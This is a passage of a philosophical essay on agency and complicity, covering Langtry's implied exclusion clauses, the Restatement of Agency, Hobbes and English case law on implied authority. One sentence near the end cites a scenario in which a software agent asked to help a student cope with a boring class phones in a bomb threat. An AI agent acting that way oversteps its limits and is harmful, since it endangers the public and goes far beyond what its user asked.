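# Implied limits on authority: when a principal answers for the means an agent chooses

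## Authorising someone, acting on their behalf, and sharing the blame

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts. Lawyers are agents for their clients, estate agents for home owners, and staff for the companies on whose behalf they sign contracts. Most principals say what they want done and leave the agent to work out how. If the agent then picks a method that is illegal, dishonest or dangerous, it may be unclear whether the principal shares responsibility for it. Moral philosophers have treated this as a problem about authorisation and complicity. Lawyers deal with it in agency law, the law of civil wrongs and criminal law.

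Suppose a woman asks her brother to sell her car and tells him only the lowest price she will take. He winds back the odometer, and a buyer pays far more than the car is worth. She seems blameless, because she neither asked for the fraud nor knew about it. But her brother had the right to sell the car only because she had authorised him, and he was selling it for her when he cheated the buyer. Whether she shares the blame seems to depend on what her request covered. It may have carried an implicit exclusion clause, a limit on a grant of authority that rules out certain means, though neither of them mentioned one.

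In *The Ethics of Shareholding*, the philosopher Bruce Langtry (2002) gives an account of how such clauses work as part of an argument that small investors should not buy shares in a company that persistently does wrong. The argument relies on the premise that a company's board acts on behalf of each shareholder, so he first has to say what it means to act on someone's behalf. A reader can accept that account and still reject the conclusion about shares.

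### Permitting, empowering and appointing

Langtry separates three senses of "authorise". In the weakest, to authorise an action is to permit it. Alice declares that she will not hinder Beryl or try to have her penalised, and that she will oppose anyone who penalises Beryl for having infringed Alice's rights. In this sense, a landowner authorises a driver to cross the property. In a stronger sense, Alice empowers Beryl by using her own right to ask third parties for their cooperation so that they will cooperate with Beryl. Langtry's example is a government minister who authorises the police to see confidential departmental records. In the third sense, Alice appoints Beryl as her agent or representative in certain matters, and Beryl acts within the terms of the appointment.

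Beryl does the action for Alice only if Alice has appointed her to do it. The driver who crosses the landowner's field is running their own errand, and the police who read the minister's files are running their own investigation. If the driver hits a cyclist on the way, the landowner may have been careless to let a bad driver in, but nobody would say the driver hit the cyclist for the landowner. The brother, by contrast, sells the car as his sister's representative. From here on, "authorise" means to appoint someone as an agent unless the text says otherwise.

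Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, draws a similar line between permission and authorisation. Permission removes a constraint, whereas authorisation transfers a power that the principal already holds. Principals cannot transfer a power they lack, so someone who does not own a house cannot authorise an estate agent to sell it. Garcia-Godinez infers that nobody can authorise a crime, because nobody has the standing to commit one. On this view, a gang leader who orders a killing has merely "delegated" it.

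Langtry disagrees, and holds that a criminal boss can authorise violence. If Garcia-Godinez were right, implicit clauses against illegal methods would be superfluous, since no grant of authority could ever extend to such methods. Much of the dispute, however, is about what "authorise" means. Garcia-Godinez is concerned with legitimate transfers of power, which outsiders have reason to respect. Langtry asks who answers for what the subordinate does, and a gang leader plainly answers for a killing he ordered, whether or not we say he authorised it. Langtry's usage is more convenient for questions of blame.

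### On her behalf, and in her interests

In the simplest case, someone acting as an agent acts on the principal's behalf. Langtry adds a case with a longer chain, in which Alice appoints a lawyer to negotiate an out-of-court settlement and the lawyer, while doing so, authorises an assistant to give the other side certain information. The disclosure turns out to be a blunder. Alice can truthfully tell the assistant that she never authorised it, and the assistant can truthfully reply that it was still done on her behalf. Alice is a source of the assistant's authority even though she never appointed the assistant.

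American law reaches much the same result. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of agency law, the assistant would be a "subagent", who is an agent of both the lawyer and Alice. Alice therefore cannot disown the disclosure merely because she never dealt with the assistant. The lawyer needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to Alice for the subagent's conduct.

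People also use "on someone's behalf" more loosely, as when they say a neighbour acted on Alice's behalf by doing, unasked, what Alice would probably have wanted. Langtry sets this usage aside because nobody appointed the neighbour.

Acting on someone's behalf is also different from acting in their interests. If the brother sells the car to a friend for the lowest price his sister would take, when he could easily have got more, he serves her interests badly but still acts on her behalf. A passer-by who scares off a car thief serves her interests without acting on her behalf. Langtry needs this distinction because he wants to say that boards that neglect small shareholders still act on their behalf. The distinction also matters for the methods an agent uses. The brother's fraud raised the price of the car, but that does not show that he committed it on his sister's behalf, nor would a loss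 to her have shown that he did not.

### What the principal is committed to

Langtry holds that the limits of an agent's authority depend on what the principal commits herself to, rather than on what she intends. Alice, the principal, can commit herself to things that never crossed her mind. If she signs a contract without reading the fine print, she may authorise Beryl, her agent, to do something that Alice does not intend. Alice may then owe debts or penalties that Beryl has run up, or have to keep promises that Beryl has made, however hard she tries to distance herself from them. She can often withdraw the authority, but this normally changes only what Beryl may do in future.

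A good reason to prefer commitment to intention is that a test of intention would reward principals for not thinking. Someone who wanted results and avoided considering the methods could later say honestly that they had intended none of them. The law of agency also relies on what passes between the parties. By the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, in accordance with what the principal has said or done, that the principal wishes the agent to act in that way. A reservation that the agent could not have known about does not limit that authority.

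The woman with the car might be cleared if her request, as a reasonable brother would have understood it, did not extend to fraud. It is not enough that she never intended a fraud. On Langtry's account, the grant of authority must itself exclude fraud, though it can do so even if she never thought about odometers. Her intentions still affect how much blame she deserves, since Langtry allows that a crime committed on someone's behalf may count less heavily against them if they never meant their agent to commit any crime.

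The idea that responsibility follows the grant of authority is much older than Langtry's paper. In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) distinguished an "actor", who speaks and acts for another, from the "author", who owns those words and actions much as an owner has goods. An actor who makes a covenant by authority binds the author as firmly as if the author had made it in person, but only as far as the commission goes. Hobbes wrote that nobody is obliged by a covenant made "against or beside the authority he gave".

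That phrase concerns covenants, and Hobbes did not offer it as a general rule about wrongdoing. His view of wrongdoing was harsher. If an actor has already covenanted to obey, and the author commands something against the law of nature (for Hobbes, the basic rules of conduct that we discover by reason), the author breaks that law and the actor does not. Few people would now accept that an earlier promise of obedience can shift all of the agent's blame to the principal.

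Hobbes also said that people who give a common representative authority "without stint" own everything the representative does, while those who set limits own no more than they commissioned. He did not say how to treat a grant like the sister's, which states hardly any limits but which no sensible person would take to be unlimited. Read literally, his rule might make her the owner of the fraud. Langtry's implicit clauses supply the limits she left unstated.

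### Why the principal shares the burden

Langtry holds principals responsible because the agent acts for them. The principal is therefore the ultimate source of the action, one of its sources, or at least part of the channel through which the original motivation reaches it. This makes the principal more than a bystander or minor helper, so the principal shares the main burden of responsibility with the agent. In Langtry's example, your press secretary issues a statement on your behalf that contains lies. You bear a substantial part of the responsibility for the lying, and a much larger part if you knew about the lies in advance and did nothing to stop them.

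The example fits awkwardly with the rest of Langtry's account. He thinks that grants of authority ordinarily exclude immoral methods, and lying to the public is usually immoral. By his own rule, then, a press secretary whom nobody has encouraged to lie would not be lying on the employer's behalf. The example works best if the employer has tolerated such lies before.

A principal may be a "source" of the agent's act because the appointment caused the agent to act, or because the agreement links the two. Blomberg (2024), in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, takes up this question in a reply to the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward, whose central case is an athlete who hires a thug to injure a rival. Bazargan-Forward holds that the agreement makes the athlete accountable for the wrongful purpose of the attack, even if the thug has forgotten the deal and attacks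 the rival over a private quarrel. Blomberg finds this hard to believe, because the athlete's reasons then play no part in explaining the attack, and the victim has no reason to look past the thug to the athlete when asking why it happened.

Langtry's wording puts him nearer to Blomberg here, since he requires the agent to act in virtue of the authority, not merely in line with it. But he does not treat causal influence as sufficient either. The acquaintance who taught the brother to alter an odometer also influenced the fraud, and may well deserve blame for it, but the brother was not acting for the acquaintance.

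### Blame, complicity and compensation

Saying that the sister "answers for" the fraud could mean several things. It could mean that she deserves blame and the buyer would be right to resent her. Blame depends on what she knew, what she should have foreseen and how carefully she chose her agent. It could mean that she is complicit, or party to a wrong that another person carried out. Langtry holds that people are complicit in any wrong an agent does on their behalf, even one they knew nothing of and would have opposed, provided that the agent acts for them because they appointed the agent. A child is not responsible for what a court-appointed lawyer does on the child's behalf, because the child authorised nobody. Or it could mean that she owes the buyer compensation for the loss, which she may owe even if she did nothing wrong.

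Ludwig (2025), in *Responsibility Magnets and Shelters in Institutional Action*, describes a case in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf but the principal does not share the blame. Adrian takes proper care in choosing Blair and gives her a power of attorney over his finances. Without his knowledge, Blair puts his savings into a protection racket. Ludwig holds that Adrian has invested in the racket, because Blair used his name and his money and the law attributes the transaction to him. But Ludwig places the blame on Blair, because they both understood that she would look after his finances by legal and moral means, and she betrayed that trust. Ludwig adds that Adrian may still owe restitution.

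Langtry would probably clear Adrian for a different reason, saying that the authority excluded such investments, so Blair did not make this one on Adrian's behalf. The two accounts agree about blame but differ about whose act it was. Ludwig's description is closer to what the bank records would show, and it makes it easier to explain why Adrian might have to give the profits back. Langtry, too, separates compensation from blame. In a note to his example of a messenger who speeds and causes an accident, he allows that an employer who never authorised the speeding may still have to compensate the injured, though the employer can leave the messenger to pay the fine.

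### Three legal terms

In law, implied authority is real authority that an agent may reasonably infer from what the principal said and did. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of an agent whose job is to drive a package across the country. The agent may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, although the principal never mentioned it. In the same way, the brother may advertise the car.

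Apparent authority is the authority that a third party reasonably believes an agent has because of what the principal said or did. Suppose the sister tells a buyer that her brother is handling the sale, but has privately forbidden him to accept payment in instalments. If he agrees to instalments anyway, the buyer may be able to hold her to the deal. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) that actual authority depends solely on what the principal and the agent have agreed, while apparent authority protects outsiders who cannot see that agreement. Hobbes gave outsiders less protection, since he thought anyone who covenanted with an actor without knowing the actor's authority did so at their own risk.

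Vicarious liability makes a person legally liable for someone else's wrong because of the relationship between them, even though the person held liable was not at fault. The standard case is an employer who must pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job. In the UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), Lord Burrows recalled the traditional English test, which covered both wrongful acts that the employer had authorised and wrongful, unauthorised ways of doing authorised work. A car dealership may therefore have to compensate a customer its salesman cheated, even if its managers forbade the trick and did all they reasonably could to prevent it.

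## How authority to reach an end extends to the means

To sell his sister's car, the brother has to give the buyer the registration papers, and he can choose whether to let buyers take a test drive. His sister mentioned neither. If she answered only for what she spelled out, she would answer for almost nothing he does. Making her answer for everything he does while selling the car would include what he does to the odometer. In *The Ethics of Shareholding*, Langtry gives rules between these extremes. He states them for a principal, Alice, who tells her agent, Beryl, "I hereby authorise you to do x". Beryl might do x by doing something else, y, which Alice did not mention.

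### Necessary and optional means

Suppose Alice authorises Beryl to do x, Beryl cannot do x without doing y, and nothing in the grant rules y out. Langtry holds that Alice has then authorised y as well, whether or not she intended it or realised that Beryl would have to do it. If nobody can legally sell a car without a safety certificate, a sister who authorises her brother to sell a car has also authorised him to get a certificate, even if she has never heard of them. This fits Langtry's view that authority depends on what a principal commits herself to, because someone who commits herself to an end also commits herself to the only way of reaching it. Alice can rule y out directly or by ruling out a kind of act that includes it. For example, a client who tells her lawyer "no lawsuits" has ruled out suing in any court.

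Usually there are several feasible ways to do what the principal has authorised. In Langtry's example, Alice appoints Beryl to buy her a luxury car, and Beryl buys a Jaguar. Langtry says that Alice did not authorise the purchase of a Jaguar, but that Beryl acted on the authority she received and bought the car on Alice's behalf. Alice can complain about the choice, but she cannot treat the car as Beryl's private purchase.

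A lawyer would probably say that Beryl had authority to buy the Jaguar, since nobody can buy a luxury car without choosing one. It also sounds odd to say that Alice never authorised the car in her own drive. The test in the American *Restatement*, which Open Casebook reproduces, gives an agent actual authority for acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. In the casebook's example, a mechanic fixing someone's brakes does not need separate permission to use a half-inch socket. But this authority has limits. The mechanic may not open a laboratory to develop new brakes, and a driver who may buy petrol for a cross-country delivery may not buy a games console for the journey.

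The disagreement is mostly about the word "authorise". Langtry uses it only for what Alice's grant specifies or requires, which lets him distinguish between Alice choosing a Jaguar and Alice leaving the choice to Beryl. That difference may affect how much blame Alice deserves if the choice turns out badly. But Langtry ties complicity to what an agent does on the principal's behalf, so Alice gains little by showing that she never authorised the means, and has to show that her grant excluded it.

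### When only an excluded means will do

Langtry presumes that grants of authority ordinarily exclude several kinds of means, including illegal and unduly dangerous ones. If Beryl can do x only by doing y, and y is an excluded means, then in standard cases her authority to do x lapses. If she does y anyway, she does not do it on Alice's behalf.

When Alice has asked for an end and ruled out the only means to it, Langtry keeps the exclusion and withdraws the authority to pursue the end. If the request overrode the exclusion, a principal could obtain a crime simply by asking for something that only a crime could achieve, and honest principals would authorise crimes whenever they failed to foresee an obstacle. If the brother finds that nobody will pay his sister's minimum price unless he hides the mileage, he no longer has authority to sell at that price, but he can ask her for new instructions.

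The American Law Institute's *Restatement* has a similar rule, under which an agent's authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the agent's acting for her. This test depends on what the agent ought to realise, whereas Langtry's wording depends on whether another way of doing x exists. The two can give different results when the agent doesn't know the relevant facts. Suppose Beryl has to deliver a parcel to an island and the only ferry has stopped running, but she has no way of knowing this when she sets off and buys petrol with Alice's money. Read literally, Langtry's rule implies that her authority had lapsed before she set off, so she did not buy the petrol on Alice's behalf. Under the *Restatement*, her authority lasts until she learns, or should have learned, about the ferry.

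The *Restatement* gives the better answer, because Beryl cannot respect a limit she has no way to discover. It applies the same idea even to the principal's death, which ends an agent's authority only when the agent has notice of it. Langtry could adopt this test without giving up anything he needs.

### When other means remain

Langtry does not say what happens when the grant excludes y but Beryl could have done x in another way. This must be one of the most common situations. The sister's car is an example, since her brother could have sold it honestly. The natural inference is that Beryl still has authority to do x, because she can still use it properly, but that she does not do y on Alice's behalf, because otherwise excluding y would have little point. The table lists this inference beside Langtry's three rules.

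| | Alice's grant does not exclude y | Alice's grant excludes y |
|---|---|---|
| y is the only way to do x | Alice authorises y, and Beryl does it on her behalf | Authority to do x lapses, and Beryl does not do y on Alice's behalf |
| y is one of several ways to do x | Alice does not authorise y, but Beryl does it on her behalf | Inference: authority to do x continues, but Beryl does not do y on Alice's behalf |

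A later passage in *The Ethics of Shareholding* weakens the inference. Langtry imagines a shareholder who tells the board that her authorisation excludes any broad pattern of wrongdoing. He argues that she would achieve nothing if she meant only that she does not authorise the wrongdoing, because agents can do things on a principal's behalf that the principal has not authorised, as Beryl did with the Jaguar. He concludes that she must mean the board may act for her only if it permits no such pattern. If the board breaks this condition, it loses its authority altogether.

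This would have drastic results in ordinary errands. The brother would lose his authority to sell the car as soon as he tampered with the odometer, so he would not be acting for his sister even when he signed the sale. A lawyer who told one lie in a long negotiation would stop representing her client, so even the honest offers she made that afternoon would not be made on the client's behalf.

Langtry does not consider a more moderate reading. Alice may mean that Beryl acts for her in pursuing x except when Beryl uses y. Beryl then steps outside her role when she uses y, but stays within it for the rest of the job. Most people would regard the lawyer who lied once this way, and the inference in the table depends on this reading.

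### The speeding messenger

In an example from Langtry, Alice authorises Beryl to deliver a message. Beryl realises that it will arrive on time only if she breaks the speed limit, so she speeds and causes an accident. Langtry argues that Alice does "not necessarily" share moral responsibility for the offence and the accident. Although Beryl was carrying out a mission that Alice had started, Alice's grant of authority may well have excluded speeding, in which case Beryl did not speed on Alice's behalf.

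However, Langtry describes the end in two ways. He says that Alice authorised Beryl to deliver a message, and then that speeding was the only way to deliver it on time. If Alice asked only for the message to arrive, Beryl did not need to speed, because she could have driven lawfully and been late. Her authority continued, and she delivered the message on Alice's behalf even though she did not speed on Alice's behalf. If Alice wanted the message to arrive by noon or not at all, Beryl's authority lapsed once she could no longer get there lawfully in time, and from then on she was not acting for Alice.

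If the exclusion stands, Beryl speeds on her own account either way, but her authority to deliver the message may differ. Suppose the message is a bid for a house, due by noon, and Beryl drives lawfully and hands it over at half past twelve. The seller accepts it anyway. If Alice simply wanted the bid to go in, Beryl has made it for her. If Alice wanted it in by noon or not at all, perhaps because she planned to bid for a different house at one o'clock, Beryl had no authority to hand it over, although the law might still protect the seller.

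If Alice has somehow lifted the exclusion, whether she has authorised the speeding also depends on which description of the task we use. If the task is just to deliver the message, speeding is an optional means, like the Jaguar, and Beryl speeds on Alice's behalf but without her authorisation. If the task is to deliver it by noon, speeding is necessary and Alice has authorised it.

People seldom explain how much a deadline matters when they ask someone to run an errand. Under the *Restatement* test in Open Casebook, the agent has to infer this as a reasonable person would. "Get this there by noon" probably expresses a preference when a friend is returning a library book, but an essential part of the task when a bidder faces a deadline. Without a test like this, either party could win the argument by redescribing the errand. Alice could say that she only wanted the other side to know something,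 which would make almost any means look optional, while Beryl could add details about when and how the message had to arrive until almost any means looked necessary.

Agents can also create the necessity themselves. Beryl could have delivered the message by bus for two pounds, say, but she spent the morning in a café, and now only a forty-pound taxi will get her there by noon. Read literally, Langtry's rule for necessary means implies that Alice has authorised the taxi, unless the fare counts as extravagant. It would be strange if Beryl could enlarge her authority by dawdling. The rule works better if it covers only means that would be necessary for an agent who had used reasonable care from the start.

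### Does responsibility split between the end and the means?

Even when nothing excludes y, Alice may object that Beryl chose it. Langtry considers a careful version of this objection, in which Alice asked for x and Beryl picked y from several ways of doing it. So Alice answers for the fact that x was done, and Beryl answers for the further fact that, given her authority to do x, she did it by doing y. On this view Alice bears no responsibility for y. Since agents nearly always have some choice of means, the objection would free principals from responsibility for most of what their agents do.

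Langtry replies with an example. Several bottles stand on a kitchen table, and a parent asks the babysitter to pour the child a drink from any of them. The babysitter picks one at random, and it happens to be the only one that contains weedkiller. The child falls seriously ill. On the objector's view, the parent might be responsible for creating a risk, but not for the poisoned drink itself. Langtry thinks this reasoning is fallacious.

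The example does not fit Langtry's rules easily, though many readers will agree that the parent cannot shift the poisoning onto the babysitter in this way. Langtry says that grants of authority ordinarily exclude unduly dangerous methods, and giving a child weedkiller to quench their thirst looks like one. If the parent's request excluded the poisoned bottle, the babysitter did not give that drink on the parent's behalf. The example would then be irrelevant to the objection, which concerns means that the principal has not excluded.

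Langtry could answer that an exclusion depends on what the agent could know. The bottles presumably looked alike to the babysitter, who had no reason to think that the request ruled one of them out. If that bottle had smelled of chemicals, a reasonable babysitter would have understood that the parent did not mean it. The *Restatement* supports this approach, since it requires agents to interpret their instructions in light of circumstances "of which the agent has notice" (as quoted in Open Casebook). The approach also agrees with the sensible answer about the ferry. It implies that if Beryl speeds because of a faulty speedometer that she had no reason to distrust, she speeds on Alice's behalf after all, but that seems tolerable because neither of them deserves blame for it.

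A more serious difficulty is that the parent's fault may have nothing to do with authority. Langtry does not explain how the weedkiller got into the bottle, but readers will probably imagine that the parent carelessly left it there. If an intruder had poisoned the bottle ten minutes earlier, and the parent gave the same instruction and the babysitter followed it, hardly anyone would blame the parent. If instead the parent had left the weedkiller there but given no instruction about drinks, and the babysitter poured one unprompted, the parent would seem almost as blameworthy as in the original story. The parent's blame therefore depends mostly on carelessness and very little on authority.

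Ludwig's account helps explain why. He holds that we cannot blame people for harm they could not reasonably have foreseen, so the parent in the intruder story is not to blame. He also observes that principals and agents trust each other. The babysitter trusted the parent not to point to a poisoned bottle, whereas Alice trusted Beryl to drive lawfully. The weedkiller example is therefore a poor guide to cases where the agent knowingly picks a bad method.

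The objector can now accept that the parent is responsible for the poisoned drink, but attribute this to carelessness instead of authorisation. To answer this, Langtry needs an example in which the principal overlooked nothing. A landlord might tell his managing agent to evict one of three families without cause, and say that he does not mind which. The agent draws lots and evicts the Okafors. Although the agent chose the family, the landlord is responsible for the eviction of the Okafors in particular, not just for the eviction of some family. His instruction allowed the agent to choose them, and he was content with that.

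This example is also limited, because the landlord's end was already wrong. Cases that combine an innocent end with wrongful means are harder. A grant of authority ordinarily excludes such means, so the principal answers for them on this basis only if she has lifted the exclusion. An editor who lets her reporters know that she tolerates bribery and then asks for a story is in much the same position as the landlord. She cannot excuse herself by saying that the reporter chose the bribe. That excuse sounds most convincing when the principal would never have tolerated the method, but in that case the grant already excludes it, so the agent does not use it on her behalf.

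Beryl's full responsibility for choosing y does not prove that Alice has none. The objector also seems to assume that whatever Beryl answers for must be subtracted from Alice's share. But Garcia-Godinez says that a principal and an agent share responsibility as gang members do when each is to blame for a killing, not by taking half each. Ludwig likewise describes ten men who beat someone to death with equal blows, and holds each of them fully responsible for the death. All ten intended the death, so the comparison cannot establish that Alice is responsible for a method she never considered.

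### One drive under two descriptions

If Beryl speeds on an errand that did not require it, the inference in the table implies that she delivered the message on Alice's behalf but did not speed on Alice's behalf. But she made only one drive, and she delivered the message by speeding. If delivering and speeding were the same event, that event seems to have been both on Alice's behalf and not. The odometer fraud is easier to separate from the sale, since the brother could alter the odometer in the garage days before he sold the car.

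A similar puzzle arises about intention. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. Davidson regards these as three descriptions of one action. The action is intentional under the first two descriptions but not under the third. Similarly, Beryl's drive could be on Alice's behalf when described as a delivery but not when described as speeding.

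Other philosophers, including Alvin Goldman and Jaegwon Kim, distinguish actions by their properties. For them, delivering the message and speeding are two actions, so the puzzle disappears. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they also have to say that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling has performed three pumpings. We don't need to settle this dispute to decide what Alice answers for, because on either view we still have to explain why her authority covers the delivery and not the speeding.

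Ludwig points out in *Adverbs of Action and Logical Form* that a slow crossing of the English Channel may be a fast swim, because "slow" compares an event with others of the same kind. "Intentionally" instead compares what someone did with what they meant to do. A man who intentionally cuts a roast that happens to be the king's venison does not necessarily cut the king's venison intentionally, because he may have meant only to cut the roast. "On Alice's behalf" is more like "intentionally", because we apply it by comparing what Beryl did with what Alice authorized her to do.

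Authority extends further than intention. If Beryl buys a green Jaguar from a dealer in Leeds, she does all of that on Alice's behalf, though Alice never thought about green cars or Leeds. On Langtry's rules, the authority Alice grants covers the details of how Beryl carries out the task, except those the grant excludes. It covers delivery by car and by the coast road, but not at ninety miles an hour. Davidson and others allow us to describe an action by its consequences, so we can describe Beryl's speeding as injuring a cyclist. She did not speed on Alice's behalf, so she did not injure the cyclist on Alice's behalf either.

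Garcia-Godinez applies Davidson's idea directly to agents. He divides a "proxy action", something a principal does through an agent, into two events, the principal's authorisation and the agent's execution. When a company announces a policy through a spokesperson, the company authorises the announcement and the spokesperson delivers it. Both act intentionally, though they may have different reasons. The company may want a professional to speak for it, while the spokesperson speaks because she has accepted the role.

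Garcia-Godinez holds that if a company leaves the wording of a policy announcement to its spokesperson and she uses derogatory language, the company has announced the policy, but the specific content of her announcement may not be attributable to it. In his view, the power the company gave her determines which description of her speech we can attribute to the company.

The derogatory words don't count as the company's because the authority it granted, as a reasonable spokesperson would understand it, excluded them. Garcia-Godinez's example therefore seems to rely on something very like Langtry's implicit clause. The company's silence about wording cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, a spokesperson who chose polite and accurate words would also be speaking only for herself, and the company would have announced a policy without saying anything in particular about it. Ludwig's *Proxy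 Assertion* notes that some spokespeople repeat a prepared statement, as Barack Obama's did in 2017 to deny Donald Trump's accusation of wiretapping, while others may explain their principal's position in their own words. That freedom would be pointless if their own words never counted as the principal's.

Garcia-Godinez also says that an agent who exceeds the authority granted has not validly exercised it. Taken strictly, this would mean that the spokesperson's insults prevented the company from announcing anything, much as one lie would end the lawyer's authority on Langtry's stricter reading. In his treatment of the spokesperson, however, the company still announces the policy. To keep that result, he has to allow that a single speech can be within the spokesperson's authority under one description and exceed it under another.

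Principals cannot choose a convenient description of what an agent did afterwards, because the terms of the authority were fixed when the agent acted. The sister, for example, cannot change what she authorized by saying that her brother sold a car on her behalf and leaving out that he cheated the buyer. Garcia-Godinez adds that a company may be responsible for its spokesperson's insults even if it is not their author. He calls this "ownership" and compares it to a dog owner having to pay for damage that the dog causes.

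Some actions are hard to divide in this way. Ludwig observes that a principal can disown the words of a spokesperson who goes wildly off script, but Adrian cannot disown Blair's investment in the protection racket. Open Casebook takes a still harder problem from the *Restatement*. A photographer allows a business manager to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. From what the photographer has said, the manager believes that this does not include making agreements that bind the photographer in other ways. A magazine sends a cheque with a notice printed on the back that endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine. The manager endorses and deposits it.

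The casebook leaves students to decide whether the manager had authority to release the claims. Under the *Restatement*'s definition, the manager seems to have lacked that authority, having understood the limit. Treating the manager's signature on the photographer's behalf as an endorsement but not a release would let the photographer keep both the money and the claims, which seems unfair to the magazine. Langtry's rule about lapse gives a more sensible result. The manager could not deposit this cheque without signing the release, which the photographer had excluded, so the authority to deposit it lapsed. The manager should have asked the photographer before signing.

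## Which means are ruled out without being mentioned, and why

The extent of an agent's authority depends largely on what the grant of authority excludes, and most principals never mention an exclusion. In *The Ethics of Shareholding*, Langtry presumes that a grant excludes methods that are "illegal, immoral, offensive, extravagant, or unduly dangerous". He doesn't define these words, and both of his examples, a speeding messenger and a gang's debt collector, involve breaking the law.

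### Five kinds of means

Suppose a man asks his builder to get planning permission for an extension, and the builder bribes a council official. The request clearly did not cover the bribe. If the builder instead stops for two minutes on a double yellow line to hand in the drawings, he also breaks the law, but few people would deny that this was part of what he did for his client.

A lawful method can still be immoral. Suppose a collector asks an agent to buy a painting from an elderly widower, and the agent spends weeks pretending to be the widower's friend. This may break no law, but the collector did not ask for this deception by asking for the painting. Bluffing is a less clear case. An agent lies if he says his client will not go above £2,000 when the client has agreed to pay £3,000. Many negotiators think such lies are part of bargaining, but some moralists disagree.

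Whether a means is offensive depends more on the audience. An agency that raises money for a hospice with posters mocking the dying has gone beyond what the hospice asked for. A poster with a mild swear word might amuse younger donors and annoy older ones, so the agency would have to know which donors the hospice cared about.

Whether a method is extravagant depends on what the principal can afford and the purpose of the errand. An employee who has to attend a meeting in Edinburgh may not charter a jet. A first-class train ticket would be ordinary at some banks and extravagant at a small charity. Whether a method is "unduly dangerous", in Langtry's phrase, depends on how the risk compares with the importance of the errand. A courier delivering a birthday card should not ride a motorcycle through flood water or take an icy road, but a courier carrying blood for an operation might reasonably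 take the icy road.

These exclusions protect different people. Extravagance wastes the principal's money, while crimes and cruel tricks mostly hurt outsiders, and a dangerous method may hurt the agent as well. A principal who doesn't mind the expense can permit extravagance without wronging anybody, but she cannot consent on behalf of a cyclist whom the agent might run over. The reason extravagance is ruled out may therefore not explain why crime is.

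Later in the paper, Langtry gives a slightly different list for company employees, who may not use "illegal, highly immoral, dangerous, extravagant or unreasonable means". He drops offensive means, excludes immoral means only if they are highly immoral, and adds "unreasonable" ones. He does not explain the changes, but the last is useful because an agent can exceed a grant by a method that is lawful, cheap and safe. In an example that Open Casebook adapts from the *Restatement*, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller, who turns out to have bullied Paul at school, slips in a clause sending any claim about the bullying to arbitration. Adam has authority to sign a contract for the books, but not one with that clause. The casebook takes the point from a 2018 case in which the court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer who signed an arbitration agreement in a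 client's hospital admission forms had no authority to do so.

### How serious a breach must be

The word "highly" sets a threshold for immorality, but neither list sets one for illegality. Read literally, both lists exclude stopping on the yellow line, so if the builder had nowhere legal to stop, his authority to deliver the drawings by van would lapse. It would also be strange for any parking offence to fall outside the grant when a lawful trick does so only if it is very cruel.

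A more sensible threshold is whether a reasonable agent would expect the principal to object or to want to be asked first. The client would want a telephone call before the agent paid a bribe, but would be irritated by a call about parking on the yellow line. The principal's likely reaction depends partly on the harm to other people and partly on the principal's own position. A haulage company that could lose its licence may care about offences that a householder would overlook.

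The exact threshold seldom matters for small breaches, because a principal who shares responsibility for something trivial has little to answer for, but it does matter when a small breach has a terrible result. Suppose Beryl, carrying Alice's message, drives at 33 miles an hour in a 30 zone, as everyone around her is doing, and hits a child she would have missed at 30. If Alice's grant covered driving at 33, then on Langtry's account Beryl drove at that speed on Alice's behalf, and Alice is complicit in the injury.

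The *Restatement* test in Open Casebook is based on the agent's reasonable understanding "when the agent determines how to act", so the seriousness of Beryl's speeding should depend on the risk she could see while she was driving, rather than on the injury that followed. This is a reason to treat even slight speeding as excluded, since anyone can see that it might kill someone, and to be more relaxed about parking.

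### Limits that nobody thought of

Principals could not list all these exclusions. The legal scholar Robert Sitkoff (2013) observes that they can hardly ever anticipate everything that might happen, and that giving instructions for everything they do anticipate is almost always impractical. Some possibilities are too strange to occur to anyone. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, discuss a scenario in which a student asks a software agent for help coping with a boring class, and it phones in a bomb threat. The student's request surely did not cover this, although the student never considered the possibility.

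Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the same puzzle in a note beside section 70 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone tells me to show the children a game, I teach them to gamble with dice, and he says he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether he must have thought of ruling out the dice game when he gave the order. He need not have. He is telling the truth about what he meant, even if gambling never occurred to him.

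Wittgenstein was discussing whether we can understand a word such as "game" without being able to say exactly where its boundaries lie. He was not offering a theory of authority, and his note doesn't explain what ruled out dice if the man never thought of them. One suggestion is that he would have said no if I had asked him about dice. But he might also have said no to chess, because he had a miserable time at a chess club thirty years ago. If I teach the children chess and he complains that he didn't mean that sort of game, I can fairly reply that he should have told me. He would have refused both games, so the fact that he would have refused can't be the whole explanation. The difference is that I should have known he would object to dice.

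Langtry's account leaves room for implied limits on authority, although he does not discuss how they arise. If people can commit themselves to terms they have never thought about, as they do when they sign a contract without reading it, they can presumably also withhold authority for means they never considered.

English judges have a test for contract terms that nobody wrote down. In *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939), Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an "officious bystander" who suggests, while the parties are making their bargain, that they put some point in writing. If they would both have testily silenced him with "Oh, of course!", the term is part of the contract. If a bystander had asked the woman with the car whether her brother should leave the odometer alone, she would have given that answer. Her brother probably would have too, even if he was already planning the fraud, because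 he could hardly have said anything else to her face.

The test therefore works best if it concerns what the parties could decently have said to each other, not what they privately thought. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in *Marks and Spencer v BNP Paribas* (2015), where Lord Neuberger explained that the question is what reasonable people in the parties' position would have agreed. If the bystander had asked about dice, both of us would have said "of course not", but the answer about chess would have surprised me as much as the bystander.

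### Two cases and four answers

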